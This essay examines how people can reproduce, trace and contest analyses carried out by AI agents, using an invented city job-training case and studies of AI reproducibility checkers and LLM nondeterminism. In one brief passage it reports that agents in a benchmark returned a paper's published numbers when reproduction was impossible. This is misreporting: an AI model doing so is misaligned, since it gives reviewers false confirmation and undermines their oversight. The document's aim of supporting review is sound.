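# Reproducibility, traceability and contestability in the review of work done by AI agents

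## What a reviewer of an agent's analysis needs to establish

Reproducibility, traceability and contestability let people review an analysis after an AI agent has finished it. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the work gets the same result. Traceability means that a reviewer can find where each claim in the report came from. Contestability means that a person affected by the result can force a re-examination and a correction. All three are older than AI agents. Scientists were already struggling to repeat each other's experiments in the seventeenth century, and courts review how officials reach their decisions. They matter for agents because researchers, companies and public bodies now have agents carry out whole analyses, from choosing the data to writing the conclusion, and then act on the conclusion.

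### How an agent carries out an analysis

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own next steps towards a task. The model itself only produces text, including code, but tools let it search a database, open a file or run the code it has written. Programmers long used the word "agent" so loosely that Willison avoided it until he settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025).

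The loop starts with an instruction from a person. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the output, and the model reads that output before choosing the next step. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, contrasts this with systems in which programmers set the path in advance. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps are needed. The loop ends when the task is complete or when the agent hits a limit set by the developers, such as a maximum number of iterations. A run is one complete execution, from instruction to final report.

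An automated analytical workflow is a chain of steps from a question to a reported conclusion in which an agent carries out most of the steps. Anthropic uses "workflow" alone for systems with a fixed path, which is close to the opposite. In *Evidence-based AI*, Luechtefeld and Hartung (2026) lay out such a chain for toxicology: frame the question, retrieve studies, screen them, extract the data, appraise the risk of bias, synthesise, and turn the synthesis into a recommendation. A small mistake in screening passes into the extracted data and from there into the recommendation. They warn not only of a wrong answer but of "a wrong workflow that appears internally coherent". Their article is a proposal and reports no test of the chain.

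In an invented example, a city gives an agent its files and asks whether a job-training programme raised employment. The agent reads 8,000 records and drops 600 that have no current address. It then uses regression, a statistical method, to estimate how employment differed between people who took the training and comparable people who did not. It reports a rise of 0.4 percentage points, which it describes as "no clear effect", and the city ends the training provider's funding.

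Leaving out the 600 people without a current address could change the result substantially. They may have lost their homes, or they may have moved away for a new job. If the training raised employment among them by 10 points, and the mix of trained and untrained people was the same as in the other 7,400 records, the estimate for everyone would be about 1.1 points instead of 0.4. The report would read equally well with either estimate. Computational work has long had this weakness. According to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), researchers make many decisions about data selection during a study that can affect the results, and most scientists do not use the tools that would record them.

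### Three questions about the 0.4

A reviewer of the city's report, who might be an auditor, a journalist or the training provider itself, would want to know whether the work is reproducible. Reproducibility is the degree to which repeating the work gives the same result, so a useful claim of reproducibility specifies what was held fixed and how close counts as the same. If an auditor runs the agent's saved code on the same 8,000 records, she should get 0.4 again. If she gives the agent the question again, it writes new code and may treat the missing addresses differently, even with every setting unchanged, because a language model can answer the same input in different ways. A second answer of 0.3 is probably the same result for a city deciding about funding, but a failure for a programmer testing whether the code still works.

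The reviewer would also ask where the 0.4 came from. Traceability is the ability to follow a claim in the report back to the data, steps, model and human decisions that produced it. Here the path runs from the sentence in the report to the regression output, the code, the 7,400 records that went in, the step that removed the other 600, and whoever approved that step, if anyone did. A finished report can leave out all of this. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an examination by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of two open-source systems that automate research. They identified four ways such systems go wrong, including overlap between training and test data and the selection of results after the fact. A reader could easily miss these problems in the final paper alone, and detecting them required the logs and code of the full workflow.

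Contestability is the ability of a person with standing to challenge a result, have it reconsidered by someone with the power to change it, and obtain a correction. In the example, the training provider clearly has a claim to standing, and the people in the records may have one too, although none of them instructed the agent. People agree less about this condition than about the other two. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions on a proposed Australian ethics framework. The framework called for "an efficient process" by which a person could challenge an algorithm's use or output. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but they agreed that it exists to protect individuals and expected it to need the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. Most submitters were academics or companies, so the sample includes few of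 the people most likely to need such a process.

Lyons and colleagues treat contestability as broader than explanation and recourse, which people confuse with it. An explanation describes how a result arose but does not change it. "Recourse", in one computer-science usage, means telling a person which inputs to change to get a different answer from the model, and it assumes that the original answer was correct. A training provider that is told "place forty more graduates next year and the result will change" has recourse, but it still has no way to argue that the 600 records belonged in the analysis.

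*AgentArcEval* (2025), a method for evaluating the design of agent systems, gives engineers a way to check contestability. A stakeholder questions a specific outcome, the agent explains how it produced that outcome, and the stakeholder can submit counter-evidence, reject the result or ask for human review. The engineers then measure how long disputes take to resolve and what share end in a meaningful correction. That share is hard to interpret by itself, since a low figure could mean that the analyses are sound or that the reviewers never change their minds.

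### Each condition can hold without the others

Suppose the 600 missing addresses mostly belong to people who moved for work. The saved code drops these people every time, so every repetition gives the same wrong answer, 0.4. That agreement may even make people trust the number more. If an outside company runs the analysis as a closed service, the city can reproduce the 0.4 as often as it likes, but it cannot trace how the number was produced and so never learns that a filter removed 600 people.

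An answer can also be traceable without being reproducible. If the city keeps a complete record of the run and asks the agent again a month later, the agent might this time keep the 600 and report 1.1. The second run would not reproduce the original answer, but an auditor could still work out exactly how the agent arrived at 0.4. *Stay traceable*, guidance from the publisher Frontiers for researchers who use AI, says that traceability does not require exact reproducibility, only documentation clear enough for someone else to understand what the researchers did, why, and what they verified.

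Both of these conditions can hold while contestability fails. The log may be complete and the code may run, but on a city server that the training provider has no right to access, and with no official responsible for hearing a complaint. Public descriptions of agents suggest that this problem gets little attention. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and noted which controls each one clearly described. Records of the agent's actions were clearly described in 37 documents, an independent check on the work in 4, and a way to challenge an action in 1, which was a general paper on designing contestable AI rather than a description of an agent. Another 28 mentioned a way to challenge an action but gave too little detail to count.

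These numbers are limited evidence. One person did the primary coding, and a research paper about a coding agent is unlikely to describe an appeals process. Deployers (the organisations that use an agent to produce an analysis) may also have procedures that they never publish. The count therefore doesn't estimate how many deployers offer a way to object. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were unusually detailed about how the systems operate, which makes the score of 1 in 63 harder to attribute to thin documentation.

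Contestability can also exist alone, in a limited form. Suppose the city lets the training provider appeal to a panel that can restore the funding, but nobody kept the code or the log. The panel can hear the provider's case, order a new analysis and reverse the decision, but it cannot find out what went wrong in the original analysis. Having one of the three conditions does not guarantee the others. They still reinforce each other a great deal, because a challenger who can point to the 600 records has a much stronger case than one who can only say that the number looks low.

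### Reviewability and administrative law

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) did much to develop the idea of building automated processes so that outsiders can review them, which they called reviewability. They argued that problems often start in the system's purpose, in bad assumptions or in the organisation around it, whereas much accountability research at the time tried to explain the inner workings of models. Reviewability covers decisions that a machine makes and information that a human uses to make a decision, so the city's report would fall within it.

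This approach comes from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The court asks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant or factually inaccurate, whether there was any appearance of bias, and whether the person responsible for the decision made it rather than leaving it entirely to someone else. With a few exceptions, such as discrimination, it does not ask whether the decision was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons. A judge can do all this without access to the official's mind, and by the same logic a reviewer can assess an automated decision without understanding the model, by examining which factors the designers selected, what data went in, and which outputs people relied on.

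A review only works if the records exist. Cobbe and colleagues want records from every stage, from commissioning the system and building the model to making decisions with it and investigating it afterwards. They insist that the records show what actually happens, because daily practice drifts from the written procedure. They also warn against keeping everything, since too much material can overwhelm a reviewer and the records may expose people's private data.

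The court's questions fit the city's case fairly well. A reviewer can ask whether the analysis left out relevant information, in this case 600 people, and whether an official decided to end the funding or the city in effect left that decision to the agent. The fit is worse in two respects. First, in the framework, developers clean the data and choose the variables before the system goes into use, when managers can approve those choices. An agent makes them during a run, perhaps minutes before it writes the report, and no manager sees them unless the city has built in a pause. Second, a judge holds back from ruling on the merits because she should not replace an official's judgement with her own, but a reviewer of a regression wants to know whether the answer is right.

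### Reproducing and replicating a result

Scientists test whether a result is right partly by repeating the work, but they have never quite agreed on what to call this. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, credits the geophysicist Jon Claerbout as one of the first to address the problem in computational research. For Claerbout, reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same data and getting the same output, which "a clerk can do". Replicating it meant writing new software from the published description and getting similar enough results. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery used the two words in nearly the opposite senses. The National Academies' definitions are close to Claerbout's but distinguish the terms by whether the data are new. Reproducing means using the original data and code, often with the expectation of near bitwise agreement,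 while replicating means asking the same question with new data, where agreement is a matter of degree.

When an agent is given the same question twice, its second analysis fits neither of these definitions. It uses the same data, so it is not replication as the National Academies define it, and it uses new code, so the clerk's test does not apply. The closest term is "results reproducibility", which comes from Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis and which Plesser prefers. For data analysis, it allows different code on the same data. Because the terminology is unclear, it is safer to state what stayed fixed than to rely on the word "reproducibility" or "replication".

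Human researchers do not set a very high standard for reproducibility. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen, 2026) cites an attempt to reproduce the 30 most cited AI studies, which found an average reproducibility rate of 50 per cent. It also describes a much older case, in which Christiaan Huygens reported that water unexpectedly stayed suspended in a vacuum. Robert Boyle, who had the only other machine that could test this, could not reproduce the effect from Huygens's description, and Huygens eventually had to come to the laboratory himself.

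### What changes when the analyst is an agent

Mo's main argument is that once an agent's run has finished, no researcher is left who can show a reviewer how the work was done. She makes this argument in a position paper, not from an experiment of her own. Peer review and the other safeguards of science assume a human author. People often cannot explain their own reasoning well, but colleagues accept their explanations because a researcher who misleads them loses reputation, can face sanctions, and has to deal with follow-up questions. An agent has no career to lose, and although it will answer questions, its answer is new text that may not match what happened during the run. If the training provider's director asks the agent why it dropped the 600 records, it will probably give a sensible reason, but she will need the log to check whether that was why it dropped them.

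Volume and speed make this worse. Mo describes an agent that goes through 10,000 configurations overnight. No person can read all of that or document it afterwards, so reviewers have to choose what to look at, and the software has to record the work as it happens. The city's agent might have tried thirty versions of the regression before it reported one. Mo also estimates that the gap between scientific output and people's capacity to check it could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. I would not put weight on those multiples, because they extrapolate from the length of the tasks that agents can complete rather than the number of results that need checking, and they assume that checking capacity stays the same.

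Mo accepts that humans bear formal responsibility for what agents do, but argues that existing checks cannot cope with thousands of unsupervised decisions, even if agents are only tools. Mo also argues that having AI systems do the checking would still require human judgment, because somebody would have to check each checker until a human judged the result. This concern is fair when one model gives its opinion of another's reasoning, but much weaker for an ordinary script that counts 8,000 records going in and 7,400 coming out.

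Agents have an advantage here as well. A human analyst who deletes 600 rows from a spreadsheet may leave no trace and may not remember doing it, whereas the software around an agent can log every tool call automatically. Mo wants such logs to take the place of the reputation and sanctions that apply to people. They can do so only partly, because they show a reviewer what the agent did but nobody can sanction a log. Mo therefore also wants a specific human to be responsible for verifying each contribution from an AI system. In the city's case, a named official would have to answer to the training provider for the exclusion of the 600 records, even though no official chose to exclude them.

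## Repeating an agent's analysis

An official who has to defend the 0.4 to the training provider will want someone to repeat the work first. An auditor can rerun the agent's saved code, replay the recorded run, give the agent the same task in a fresh run, or have another model or a person analyse the data independently. Each method holds different things fixed and so tests something different.

### Rerunning the saved code

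The auditor runs the agent's scripts in their original order on the city's 8,000 records, without a language model, and compares the output with the report. She needs the data, the code, the software it ran on and the random seeds, which are starting numbers that make a program's random draws the same each time. The regression should then give 0.4 again, to nearly every decimal place. The National Academies' *Automated Research Workflows for Accelerated Discovery* (2022) notes that programs which split a calculation across processors can produce slightly different numbers from the same input. She should therefore decide how large a difference to accept before she runs anything.

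If the numbers match, she knows that this code and these data produce the reported figure and that nobody mistyped it. A match doesn't show whether the code should have dropped the 600 people, or how many other regressions the agent tried.

A rerun can prove even less than that. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that a script may rebuild a table from saved numbers without repeating the analysis behind them. If the city's last script only reads 0.4 from a results file and prints it, every rerun will print 0.4. The auditor therefore has to start from the 8,000 original records, not the agent's cleaned file of 7,400. She also has to check that she has the right scripts, since an agent may rewrite a file several times during a run, and the last version may not be the one that produced the number. If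 a script called a language model, perhaps to sort case notes into reasons for leaving the programme, she also needs the saved answers from those calls.

### Replaying the run

In a replay, the auditor reruns the agent's software with the recorded responses. When the software calls the model, it receives the text the model produced the first time, and when it uses a tool, it receives the recorded output. The auditor needs the same version of the software and a complete trace, which is the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and outputs in one run. She doesn't need the model, so a replay still works after the provider has withdrawn it.

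If the replay produces the same report, she knows the trace contains every response needed to get from the city's instruction to "no clear effect". She can stop at the step where the agent removed the 600 records, read what it saw just before, and count the regressions it ran before it reported one.

A replay doesn't show her whether the agent would do the same again, because the model makes no choices in it. She also can't use a replay to find out what would have happened if the city had told the agent to keep people without an address, because the recorded responses were produced under the original instruction. A carefully edited trace would also replay without trouble. She can catch some edits by replaying only the model's responses and running the code again on the original data, which would expose a recorded tool output that doesn't match the new one.

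### A fresh run with the same configuration

In a fresh run, the auditor gives the same agent the same task and data and lets the model respond again. She has to use the same prompts, surrounding program, tools, settings and model snapshot, which is a dated, fixed version of a model that users can call by name. Even then, the analysis can come out differently, partly for numerical reasons.

Suppose the fresh run gives 0.3 and again drops the 600. This is weak evidence that the first answer was not a fluke. If the agent drops these people in only half of its runs, a single fresh run will agree with the original half the time. More runs help with that problem, but not with a habit that the model shows in every run, such as deleting incomplete records without considering who they belong to.

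A fresh run is often more useful when its result differs from the original. If it gives 1.1, the auditor can compare the two sets of code and find that the treatment of missing addresses explains the difference.

### An independent analysis

To repeat an agent's analysis, another model, or a statistician who has not seen the agent's work, receives the question and the data and makes all the choices again. The auditor has to keep the exact question, the original records and a description of what each column means, and should withhold the agent's code and answer until the new analysis is complete. Dong and colleagues cite a benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, in which agents with access to the published paper sometimes returned its numbers when missing materials made them impossible to reproduce.

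If the statistician also gets about 0.4, the result does not depend on one agent's habits. This is the strongest agreement any of the four methods can give, but it is limited because analysts share conventions, and two language models trained on similar text may share more of them than a model and a person do. Analysts working from the city's files also cannot discover people the city never recorded there.

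If she arrives at 1.1, the disagreement doesn't show who is right. Somebody still has to decide whether people without a current address belong in the analysis, and may need other data, such as payroll records, to learn what happened to them.

### What has to be kept

Most of the material is cheap to save during the run and difficult to recover later. The table shows which items each method needs.

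| Item | Saved code | Replay | Fresh run | Independent analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, with checksums | Yes | If code runs again | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's code, in the order it ran | Yes | In the trace | No | Hold back |
| Software environment | Yes | If code runs again | Yes | No |
| Random seeds | Yes | If code runs again | If set in advance | No |
| Full prompts | No | Yes | Yes | The question only |
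| The agent's surrounding program | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recorded model and tool responses | If the code uses them | Yes | No | No |
| Tool versions | If the code uses them | If tools run again | Yes | No |
| Copies of web pages retrieved | If the code uses them | In the trace | Yes | If they are evidence |
| Model snapshot and settings | No | No | Yes | No |

A checksum is a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. If someone changes one digit in one of the 8,000 records, the string changes, so the auditor can compare checksums to confirm that she has the file the agent read. A checksum cannot restore the old file, so a city that updates its employment records every month also needs to keep a copy of the version the agent read.

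Repeating an analysis may require the software environment as well as the code and data. The National Academies warn that a result can be impossible to reproduce when nobody can recreate the versions of the programming language and system libraries used to produce it. A container, which packages code with everything it depends on, solves much of this problem.

The full prompts include the question that the city typed, the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, and anything that the surrounding program inserted, such as the date or a summary of earlier steps. If the agent looked up the local unemployment rate on a website, the city should save the page as well as the link.

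The same model name can also refer to different models over time. Google pointed "gemini-flash-latest" at one model in January 2026 and at another in May, so an auditor who copied the city's January configuration exactly would have got a different model in June.

### What breaks over time

A fresh run is the hardest of the four to repeat later because the provider must still offer the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail (*Model deprecations*). Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose snapshot dates from 29 September 2025, retired on 30 November 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to retire on 22 January 2027. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. It set the shutdown of the original GPT-5 snapshot for 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the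 date in the snapshot's name.

Disputes can easily last longer than that. If the city had run its agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in early September 2026, the training provider would have had less than three months to ask for a rerun on the same model.

When a request fails, the auditor at least knows that the model is no longer available. Google sometimes redirects the request to another model instead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began routing every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor who repeated an analysis after the switch might have attributed a different result to chance when the cause was the change of model. Google Cloud, the company's separate platform for businesses, typically returns an error for a retired model, which is much safer for repeating an analysis.

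Access to a model can also depend on the customer. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, so the city might have been able to do a fresh run when an outside auditor with a new account could not. Google said at the time that these models were not deprecated. About six weeks later, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and scheduled requests to be rerouted automatically from 1 December.

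The rest of the configuration changes as well. In September 2026, Google replaced the May version of a ready-made agent that runs on Google's servers with one that has different built-in tools. The old version changed a file by rewriting all of it, whereas the new one replaces selected lines and has dedicated tools for searching files. Google planned to shut the old version down on 5 October, less than five months after launching it. OpenAI set 30 November as the end date for prompts that customers had stored on its servers. A city that had recorded the reference to a stored prompt but not its text would then no longer know what it had asked.

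Providers can also remove settings that the original analysis used. Temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, was for years a standard setting to record. Anthropic removed it from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, which now returns an error for requests that include it. Older versions still accept it for older models. Google deprecated the same setting in July.

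Deployers have some ways to keep an analysis repeatable after the model is retired. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but an auditor cannot use a preserved model that nobody serves. A deployer that chooses a model with downloadable weights can keep its own copy. Otherwise, the practical option is to do several fresh runs while the model is still available and store them with the report. Once the model is unavailable, the auditor can still rerun the code, replay the trace or commission an independent analysis.

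### Early tests of AI checkers

Repeating an analysis takes skilled labour, so researchers have tried to hand this work to AI. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment with human teams, which is already dated. The experiment randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and had them recompute results from published social-science articles. Some teams worked without AI, some worked with its help, and the AI-led teams had to let an AI do the checking with as little guidance as possible.

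The AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points below that of the human-only teams. The AI-led teams used models from 2025 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence of what an agent could do at the end of 2026.

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found significantly fewer major errors. They found 0.4 more major errors per team than the AI-led teams. An official who checks the city's analysis with an AI assistant might likewise confirm its figure of 0.4 and overlook the 600 missing people. It is unclear whether better assistants would close the gap with human-only teams, since the gap could come from the quality of the models or from the way people rely on them.

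Around the same time, *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents without human partners on 112 social-science papers that experts had already tried to reproduce. Each agent received a paper, its data and code, and a list of its main findings, and had to score the paper from 1 (major findings irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). All three existing agents ran on the 13 May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. The best of them, CORE-Agent, gave the right score for 21.4 per cent of the papers, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

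Much of this failure came from missing answers. CORE-Agent produced a valid score for only 46.4 per cent of the papers, and about 46 per cent of those scores were correct. Hu and colleagues then built REPRO-Agent by giving CORE-Agent further instructions, including one to write down a provisional score at the start. REPRO-Agent produced a valid score for 92.9 per cent of the papers, and about 39 per cent of those scores were correct, which raised overall accuracy to 36.6 per cent. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from answering more often. The correct score was 4 for 48 of the 112 papers, so a program that always answered "4" would have been right 43 per cent of the time, more often than any agent in the study.

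When agents wrongly judged a paper irreproducible, the most common reason was that they could not find files that were in another folder of the package. When they passed an irreproducible paper, they had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42 per cent of cases. Both mistakes would matter in the city's case, where a checker has to read the filter in the code and compare two numbers.

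According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company planned to shut down the GPT-4o snapshot used in these tests on 23 October 2026. After that date, nobody can rerun the original REPRO-Bench experiments through OpenAI's standard service.

### Checking agents in 2026

Reading a paper takes much less work than running its code. In *ARA*, Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that only reads. It turns the text into a diagram of data sources, methods, experiments and results, and calculates a content score from how fully the paper describes each item. A second score, for structure, measures how well the items connect, for instance whether the paper describes a step that produces each table. The overall score is the square root of the two multiplied together. A paper with 0.9 for content and 0.4 for structure would get 0.6, a little less than the ordinary average of 0.65, so good description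 cannot fully make up for missing links. If the city's report never explained how 8,000 records became 7,400, this method could in principle detect the gap, but it could not detect that the regression was wrong.

Riehl and colleagues report accuracy of about 61 per cent on three sets of papers, including the REPRO-Bench papers, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. This figure is probably not comparable with 21.4 per cent, because ARA's scores for the REPRO-Bench papers were wrong by 1.19 points on average. If 61 per cent of the scores had been exactly right, the average error could not have exceeded 1.18 points, since no score on a scale from 1 to 4 can be off by more than 3.

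The numbers would fit if accuracy meant the average over four yes-or-no questions for each paper ("is it a 1?", "is it a 2?" and so on), where a wrong score still gets two of the four right. On that reading, ARA gave exactly the right score to about 21 per cent of the papers, and random guessing would have an accuracy of 62.5 per cent. This reading is inferred from the published figures, but it is supported by ARA's low F1 score of 13 per cent, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. ARA's scores were fairly stable when the same model read the same paper again, but that doesn't show they were right.

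Dong and colleagues went further by having agents run papers' code at STAI-X 2026, a machine-learning conference. Authors first filled in a checklist giving the command to run, the expected output and any known limits for each table and figure. One agent then had up to 30 minutes to check each result, and another decided whether the authors needed to explain or repair something. Human reviewers approved every request before it went to the authors. The first round used GPT-5.5 and the second used GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are much newer than the models in the 2025 studies, but OpenAI already recommends replacing its older models with GPT-6 models.

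The agents checked 133 results from 36 papers. They obtained new output for only 48, and some of that came from shortened experiments. Fully reproducing 68 of the results would have taken more time or computing power than the conference had. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a paper is wrong. The agents asked for no action on 68 of the 85 results they could not run, but they asked for action on three that ran successfully, because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

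After human review, 20 requests went out about ten papers, 14 of them for missing code. All ten research teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every request. The agent had recommended closing six of them because the missing code had arrived, although it had not reproduced the full result. Human reviewers also overruled the agent, once because code it had reported missing was elsewhere in the files. The process found real problems and got them fixed, but the number it missed is unknown.

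Other checking efforts in 2026 had similar limits. Dong and colleagues describe an initiative to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The initiative's organisers had to withdraw a claim that a result was wrong because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. At another conference, MLSys, an agent sometimes reviewed the authors' training logs without repeating the training.

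The STAI-X agents' results also varied between runs. When Dong and colleagues repeated the first-round check three times on 39 results from the ten papers, GPT-5.6 Sol called for action on 22, 25 and 21. With blank checklists, the numbers rose to 28, 29 and 27, which suggests that the authors' explanations led the agents to ask for less. This was often reasonable, because an author who cannot share private data has nothing to fix.

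But the checklist could also keep an agent from finding an error. For one table, the authors wrote that their code assembled it from saved results, and none of the three agents that read this checked the underlying experiments. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers further back and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. If the city stated that its analysis "covers participants with a current address", a checking agent might accept the 600 missing records as a stated limit and never ask what happened to those people.

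## Why a language model can answer the same input differently

When Dong and colleagues repeated their check of the same results, GPT-5.6 Sol called for action on a different number of them each time. Language models vary like this partly because the software that runs them usually picks each word partly at random. Turning off this randomness doesn't remove all the variation, because the arithmetic inside the model can vary slightly depending on how busy the server is.

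### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.7 is drawn about seven times in ten, and adds it to the text. The model computes the scores for the next token from this longer text.

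Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours tokens with high scores. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the city's agent is writing the code that handles missing addresses and only two tokens are plausible, "drop" with a score of 2 and "keep" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "drop" 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88 per cent of the time. The formula can't divide by zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which programmers call greedy sampling.

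A user can still make the draws repeatable at a higher temperature by setting a seed, but the tokens will match only if the probabilities also match.

A language model often gives different answers to the same input even at a temperature of zero, which in theory should make the answer the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identified the main cause.

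### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. They round off whatever doesn't fit, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab gives this example, in which 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

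(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact sum of 0.1 and 1e20 has 22 digits, but the usual format keeps only about 16, so the computer rounds the sum to 1e20 and loses the 0.1 before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. The same problem occurs with much smaller numbers. The lab added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

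The operations that a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on the order in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work. Many engineers blamed the variation on that order, because a GPU spreads a sum across many small cores, and the total could change from one run to the next if it added their partial results as they finished. But when the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time. If a server received exactly the same requests from all its users again, it would give the same answers.

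However, a server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, which makes much better use of the GPU. The batch size rises and falls with traffic, which no single user controls. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up a sum differently for different batch sizes.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the batch contains only this sum, two cores each add a pair, giving (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch contains four such sums, each core takes whole sums and adds from left to right, giving ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*.

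Suppose the computer keeps only three significant digits and the four numbers are 1230, 4, 4 and 4. The busier server adds them from left to right. 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and the same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1230. The quieter server adds them in pairs. 1230 + 4 again rounds to 1230, but 4 + 4 is 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

In a real model the differences are far smaller, and most are harmless, but they matter when two tokens have almost equal scores. If "drop" scores 2.00001 and "keep" scores 2.00000, a tiny error can reverse their order, and greedy sampling then picks "keep". The model computes every later token from text that includes the changed one, so the rest of the code, and therefore its treatment of 600 people, may also differ.

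To measure how far such a change spreads, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *LLM-42*. They then repeated the requests with other traffic on the server and compared the answers, each 512 tokens long. Usually, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched to the end. After the first difference, most pairs of answers differed again almost immediately. The comparison counts exact tokens, so it can't distinguish a reworded sentence from a different conclusion.

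### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation on a large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. After the lab switched to kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

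The test covers one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 doesn't predict how much outputs would vary on another task. Answers with more near-ties would probably diverge more often. But the lab removed all the variation by changing the kernels, which is strong evidence that it had found the cause.

Secondary accounts can give the wrong impression of which model this was. Willison's (2025) short note, which shares the title of the lab's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, names only Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the lab used to measure speed. The lab had it write 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each on a single GPU. This took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds (112 per cent longer) with the lab's first deterministic version, and 42 seconds (62 per cent longer) with a deterministic version that used an improved kernel. The lab does not report how much determinism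 slowed the large model.

### What it costs to remove the variation

The lab's remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the four-number example, such a kernel would always add in pairs, even when there are enough other sums to keep both cores busy. The hardest case is attention, the operation that relates each new token to the text before it. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, but use more or fewer pieces when the number of free cores changes. The lab instead fixes the piece size at 256, so 1,000 tokens always divide into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

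Developers of serving software, which runs models and answers users' requests, adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program, later the same month. vLLM, which the lab had modified for its experiments, now has a deterministic mode too.

SGLang's deterministic mode slows every request in a batch, even if only one needs it, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only about 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer. A provider with thousands of customers therefore has a reason not to turn the mode on for one auditor.

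Their own system, LLM-42, limits the slowdown to requests that need deterministic output. The server generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in blocks of, for example, 64 before the user sees them. The recomputation always has the same shape, so its kernels always add in the same order. If the recomputed tokens match, the server releases them. If the fifth one differs, the server keeps the first four, replaces the fifth with the recomputed token, discards the rest and continues from there. With one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second.

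The evidence conflicts on how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6 per cent slower on the other. Zhao and colleagues, who built a competing system, found LLM-42 slower than batch-invariant kernels.

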